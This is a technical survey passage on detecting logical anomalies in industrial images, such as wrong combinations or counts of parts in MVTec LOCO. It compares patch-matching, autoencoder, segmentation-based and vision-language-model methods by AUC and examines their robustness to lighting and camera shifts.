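Kamb and Ganguli's theory suggests when this would work for invalid combinations. Suppose the training set contains only the ten matching pairs, and the detector adds a little noise to $[0|2]$. A perfectly trained model with no restrictions would turn the input into one of the two closest training images, $[0|0]$ or $[2|2]$, with a squared error of 2. A local model that handles the top and bottom separately would find a perfect match for each and return $[0|2]$ unchanged.

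The unrestricted model would also turn every new normal digit into a training digit, which would raise the error on inliers. A real model falls somewhere between these two extremes, and where it falls depends partly on the amount of noise. With little noise, networks rely on small patches, so a model would probably clean up the two parts of a chimera separately and leave the combination unchanged. With more noise, it could replace a mismatched part, but it would also change the slant and stroke width of normal digits, which would raise their errors too.

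## How do detectors check whether familiar parts belong together?

The most accurate detectors first identify the parts in an image, then compare their number, size and arrangement with those in normal images or with a written rule. On the standard set of test photographs, the best detectors separate invalid combinations from normal products almost perfectly. But two of the strongest lose more than half their advantage over chance when some photographs are darker or show the product slightly smaller.

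Most of this work comes from industrial inspection, where a product can be faulty even when every part is sound. For example, a bag might contain two long screws instead of a long one and a short one. Researchers call this a *logical anomaly*, as opposed to a *structural anomaly*, which is local damage such as a scratch or a dent.

### The MVTec LOCO photographs

The standard dataset, MVTec LOCO, comes from the machine-vision software company MVTec. Its 3,644 photographs show five kinds of product: breakfast boxes, juice bottles, boxes of pushpins, bags of screws, and splicing connectors for electrical wires. The training set has 1,772 normal images and the validation set has 304 more. The remaining 1,568 images are for testing, and 993 of them contain an anomaly.

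A normal pushpin box has 15 compartments with exactly one pin in each. Two pins in one compartment are a logical anomaly, although both pins look fine. The juice bottles are the closest counterpart to the joined digits. A normal bottle contains cherry, orange or banana juice and has a picture of the matching fruit. A bottle of cherry juice with a picture of a banana combines two parts that occur in the training images, but never together.

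Researchers score structural and logical anomalies separately, because a detector can be good at finding scratches and bad at finding wrong combinations of parts. Many papers don't score how well a detector locates a logical anomaly, since the location can be ambiguous. *SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) gives the example of a bag with two long screws, where either screw could be the mistake and the dataset marks both.

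### Why matching patches is not enough

PatchCore is a widely used detector of structural anomalies. A pretrained image-recognition network converts each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, called features. PatchCore stores a representative selection $M$ of these lists from normal images. For a new image, it finds the closest stored list for each patch, and the patch with the worst match largely determines the score:

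$$s(x) = \max_{p}\ \min_{m \in M} \|f_p(x) - m\|$$

Here $f_p(x)$ is the list of features for patch $p$.

A scratch produces a patch with no close match, but every patch showing two pins in one compartment may have one, because normal images contain many patches with pins. In the example with ten tops and ten bottoms, if each half is one patch, the mismatched pair $[0|2]$ scores 0 because both patches have a perfect match. Storing more normal patches wouldn't help, since it can only bring the closest match closer.

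*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) measures an AUC of 0.754 for PatchCore on the logical anomalies. This is well above chance, probably because some wrong combinations also create unusual patches, such as where two pins touch.

Comparing regions within an image can help. In *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped patches into larger regions and recorded how similar pairs of regions normally are. An image gets a higher anomaly score if its similarities differ from the normal ones. On the breakfast boxes, their full method had an AUC of 0.928 for logical anomalies, compared with 0.843 for matching patches alone. Matching patches alone was still better for structural anomalies.

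### Compressing the whole image

GCAD, which its developers introduced together with the dataset, has one branch for local patches and another that passes the whole image through a narrow bottleneck. The purpose of the second branch, as Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, describe it, is to learn the overall context. *EfficientAD* (2024), by Batzner, Heckler and König, develops this idea with three networks:

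1. A *teacher*, pretrained on ordinary photographs, converts the image into features.
2. A *student* that processes only small areas learns to predict the teacher's features on normal images. Its predictions are poor where there is unfamiliar local damage.
3. An autoencoder learns to produce the teacher's features from the whole image, through a bottleneck.
4. The student also learns to predict the autoencoder's output. When parts are in an abnormal arrangement, the autoencoder makes unusual errors, which the student can't predict from small areas.

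The score combines the student's two prediction errors. Comparing the autoencoder directly with the teacher would cause false alarms, because the autoencoder's output is blurred even for normal images. The student can learn this usual blur.

The autoencoder branch also uses a small latent dimension, but with features instead of pixels. It works best when the parts have a fixed layout. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) lists GCAD's AUCs for logical anomalies as 1.000 on juice bottles and 0.975 on pushpins, but only 0.560 on bags of screws, where the parts can lie anywhere. EfficientAD gets 0.581 on the screws.

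A narrow code probably can't represent all the normal arrangements of screws, so normal bags have large reconstruction errors too. A wider code could represent them, but might also represent a bag with an extra screw. In *UniSLAD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that EfficientAD's autoencoder can miss anomalies by reconstructing them.

One remedy, *PUAD* (2024), ignores the layout. It averages the features over the whole image and measures how far this average is from its normal value. Adding this to EfficientAD raised the AUC for bags of screws from 0.736 to 0.811, with both types of anomaly included. But the average contains no information about where the parts are, so it is poor at detecting a part in the wrong place.

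### Measuring the parts

CSAD, a 2024 method by Hsieh and Lai, first segments the image, assigning every pixel to a type of part. It then counts the pixels of each type in different areas of the image and compares these counts with stored counts from normal images.

Suppose each pushpin covers 1% of the image, so the 15 pins in a normal box cover 15%. An extra pin raises this to 16%. If a pin instead moves into the next compartment, the total is still 15%, but one compartment has twice the usual amount and another has none. The method therefore needs histograms of separate areas as well as the total.

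These histograms measure area, which isn't quite the same as counting. Three screws that are each a third longer than usual add as much area as one extra screw.

If the segmentation distinguishes the juices and the fruits, the histogram of a cherry bottle with a banana picture differs from every stored histogram, just as $[0|2]$ differs from all ten matching pairs. Rejecting unfamiliar pairs shouldn't cause false alarms here, because the training images include all three valid combinations of juice and picture.

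CSAD has an AUC of 0.967 on logical anomalies overall and 0.999 on bags of screws. It doesn't need hand-labelled parts, but Fučka and colleagues point out that users must tune its segmentation for each product. PSAD, which learns to segment parts from a few hand-labelled images, reaches 0.981 overall.

### Reconstructing a map of the parts

SALAD also segments the image, but keeps the whole map of the parts. It then uses reconstruction to look for mistakes in the map:

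1. Pretrained models divide the training images into parts and sort them into six types. A smaller network learns to produce this map directly from an image.
2. During training, the method alters about half of the maps. It may erase a part, add one from another image, or cover a random area with a random type.
3. A reconstruction network learns to restore the original map.
4. Another network compares the map with its reconstruction and marks the anomalous areas.

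Training on altered maps discourages the network from copying invalid ones, much like push-pull training. Pasting a part into a map also avoids the differences in lighting or texture that can reveal a spliced photograph.

SALAD detects logical anomalies with an AUC of 0.965 overall and 0.939 for bags of screws. The map accounts for only part of this performance, because the final score also includes a version of EfficientAD and a comparison of each part's average features with their normal values. The map branch alone has an AUC of 0.881, and the other two branches together have 0.930. When Fučka and colleagues replaced the automatic maps with ones based on hand-labelled parts, the full method's AUC rose to 0.987, so segmentation errors seem to cause many of the remaining failures.

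LogiCo, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the features in each part with their average and trains a network to restore the original features from altered versions. This network alone had an AUC of 0.909 on logical anomalies. Zhang and colleagues then added a second network that looks for wrong quantities in the map, which raised the AUC to 0.969. They found quantities hard to learn from the features.

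### Describing the parts in words

Other detectors use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text. For LogSAD, the developers gave OpenAI's GPT-4V a few normal images and the dataset's descriptions of its constraints, then built matching rules from the model's proposals. The detector checks each new image against these rules and also compares it with stored features of normal images.

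*TMUAD* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead stores a written record of each normal image. The record lists the types of object present, with the number, rough position and total size for each type. Several pretrained models produce these entries, using a list of possible object names. The detector writes the same kind of record for a new image, finds the most similar normal record and compares the entries one by one.

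Translating an image into text isn't enough. When Liu and colleagues had a model describe the whole image freely and measured the descriptions' similarity, the AUC was at most 0.559. Using structured records instead raised it to 0.817, and comparing the records entry by entry raised it to 0.884. Most of the benefit therefore comes from separating the parts and comparing specific properties.

A detector can also ask a vision-language model about each rule separately, such as whether every compartment contains exactly one pin. *CASCADE* (Kim, Im and Cho, 2026) investigated why these checks fail. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of normal cases accepted. Asking the model to reason step by step raised this by at most one percentage point, while marking each object separately in the image raised it from 56.7% to 97.4% on a counting rule.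 With identical circles on a blank background, the models' counts became unreliable above about ten circles, but giving each circle its own colour largely fixed this.

On rules about length and similar quantities, a coordinate grid over the image gave 69.1%, compared with 60.3% for the marks that had worked so well for counting. The main model in these tests, GPT-5-image-mini, is small and no longer recent, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

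### How well the designs work

These are average AUCs for logical anomalies over the five products, for detectors that use all the normal training images:

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Knowledge from outside the normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Patches | 0.754 | Pretrained image features |
| GCAD | Patches and the compressed whole image | 0.860 | Pretrained image features |
| EfficientAD | Patches and the compressed whole image | 0.868 | Pretrained image features |
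| CSAD | Histograms of parts | 0.967 | Pretrained segmentation, settings for each product |
| SALAD | Maps of parts | 0.965 | Pretrained segmentation, artificial mistakes |
| LogSAD | Objects and rules | 0.893 | GPT-4V, the dataset's descriptions of its constraints |
| TMUAD | Written records | 0.918 | Pretrained vision and language models, a list of object names |

Efe and Temizel measured the figure for PatchCore, and the others are published results. Small differences between methods mean little. Efe and Temizel got within 0.01 of the published values for CSAD, SALAD and LogSAD using the released networks. But when Zhang and colleagues reproduced CSAD and SALAD from the official code, they got only 0.926 and 0.917, though they were comparing these methods with their own, which reached 0.965. Still, the gap between the two reproductions is far larger than the gap between CSAD and SALAD.

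*SGDB* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the best result from late 2026, 0.982. Its method identifies the objects, measures them separately, and attaches each measurement to the right object. It then checks the measurements against explicit rules and the ranges found in normal images. In one example, a rope was 1.362 times as long as a reference object, above the normal limit of 1.174.

This approach requires people to label the parts in normal images and supply the rules. SALAD had reached 0.987 a year earlier with maps based on hand-labelled parts, so the top score hasn't improved. Without hand-labelled parts, LogiCo's best version reached 0.971 in 2026, barely above CSAD's published 0.967.

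Progress is clearer when only a few normal images are available. *LogicAD* (2025), which turns images into text and checks them with a logic program, has an AUC of 0.860 with one normal image per product. LogicQA, which asks a vision-language model a list of questions, has 0.876 with three. Kim and colleagues reached 0.932 with three by adding marks or grids suited to each rule. They say this is 0.039 better than the best method using all the normal images, but they seem to be comparing it with LogSAD's 0.893, and CSAD and SALAD score higher than 0.932.

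### The same rules in different photographs

On a production line, the lighting can change or somebody can move the camera, while the rules for a correct product stay the same. Efe and Temizel simulated this by darkening test images by 20%, 40% or 60%, or by shrinking the picture by 5%, 10% or 15% and filling in the border. Each test image randomly received one of these six changes or none, and they calculated one AUC for the whole mixture. They also calculated an AUC for each changed condition separately and averaged the six:

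| Method | Original images | Separate conditions | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

LogSAD performed much worse than CSAD and SALAD on the original images, but better than both on the mixture. SALAD's result on the mixture is slightly inflated because Efe and Temizel had to use maps of the original images instead of the altered ones.

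Results for separate and mixed conditions can differ because a change in lighting can shift all the scores. Suppose normal products score 1 in bright light and 4 in dim light, and anomalies score 3 and 6. The AUC is 1 in each condition. In the mixture, an anomaly in bright light scores lower than a normal product in dim light, so the AUC falls to 0.75. Most of SALAD's loss comes from such shifts, and a separate threshold for each condition would repair it. Most of CSAD's loss comes from separating anomalies from normal products less well even within one condition, which no choice of threshold can fix.

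Efe and Temizel's own classifier learns to distinguish original photographs from edited ones, and it never compares a test image with stored normal images. To create the edited images, a person describes the product, a language model proposes 20 ways to break the rules, and an image editor applies them to normal photographs. People remove the failed edits before training. The version in the table was trained without darkened or shrunken images. It may be more robust because its normal and anomalous training images share the same lighting and camera position, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

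This classifier can also learn the parts separately. Efe and Temizel warn that if all juice bottles belong to one normal class, the classifier may learn that every juice and every fruit picture is normal, and then accept a bottle whose juice and picture don't match. So they automatically split the normal images into groups and gave each group its own class. In a version with more varied training images, this raised the overall AUC from 0.929 to 0.949.

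VID-AD, a 2026 dataset by Nakata and colleagues, has real changes in background and lighting. Each of its ten scenes is photographed against a white background, cables and a mesh, and also in low light and out of focus. In *EviRef*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave CSAD and PatchCore 50 normal images from each test condition. CSAD's AUC still fell from 0.878 on white to 0.761 on cables. PatchCore was at chance, averaging 0.503 over the five conditions.

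EviRef, Huang and colleagues' own method, averages 0.921. It combines three comparisons with normal images: the area each type of part covers, the positions of parts relative to each other, and features of the whole image. To test a real shift, they used normal images only from the white background. The average AUC on the other four conditions fell from 0.919 to 0.860. It fell by 0.114 using whole-image features alone, by 0.034 using areas alone, and by 0.024 using relative positions alone. So measurements of parts can transfer fairly well to new conditions if the detector still identifies the parts correctly.

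Camera angle is a harder problem because EviRef measures areas and positions in image coordinates. In one case, it scored a normal tray of cookies higher than 86% of the anomalies because the tray was rotated by about 45 degrees.

### Learned rules or familiar examples

A high AUC on MVTec LOCO doesn't show that a detector has learned a rule. On the juice bottles, a detector that had memorised the three normal pairs of juice and picture would do as well as one that had learned to match the picture to the juice. Only the second would accept a new juice with the correct picture, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. Memorising the pairs is good enough for a factory that makes only three juices.

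Some of the success also depends on LogSAD's rules, which were chosen for this dataset and came partly from its descriptions of its constraints. These rules don't apply to VID-AD, so Huang and colleagues ran LogSAD there without them and got an average AUC of 0.686. The scenes also differ, so the missing rules may explain only part of the drop from 0.893.

Training on artificial mistakes raises a similar concern. LogiCo's AUC on logical anomalies was 0.857 when the training mistakes were all deleted parts, 0.934 when they were all added parts, and 0.965 when they included all four kinds of alteration. The detector evidently depends on suitable training mistakes, and violations of a new product's rules might take other forms. Efe and Temizel didn't separately test violations missing from their list of alterations either.

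In *Logical Anomaly Detection using Large Language Models*, Fučka and Skočaj propose a task that would rule out memorising normal examples. The detector receives only written rules and must judge images of the product without any normal images for comparison.

EviRef already applies one rule of this kind, to a VID-AD scene in which each rope has a label that must name the rope's colour. EviRef reads the label and checks whether the rope looks more like some other colour. This check alone raised the average AUC over all ten scenes by 0.032, so the AUC for ropes must have risen by about 0.32, from roughly 0.41 to 0.73. The check compares two parts of the same image, so in principle it could recognise a correct pair that never occurred in training. But Huang and colleagues supplied the rule themselves, and the normal images only determine whether EviRef uses it.
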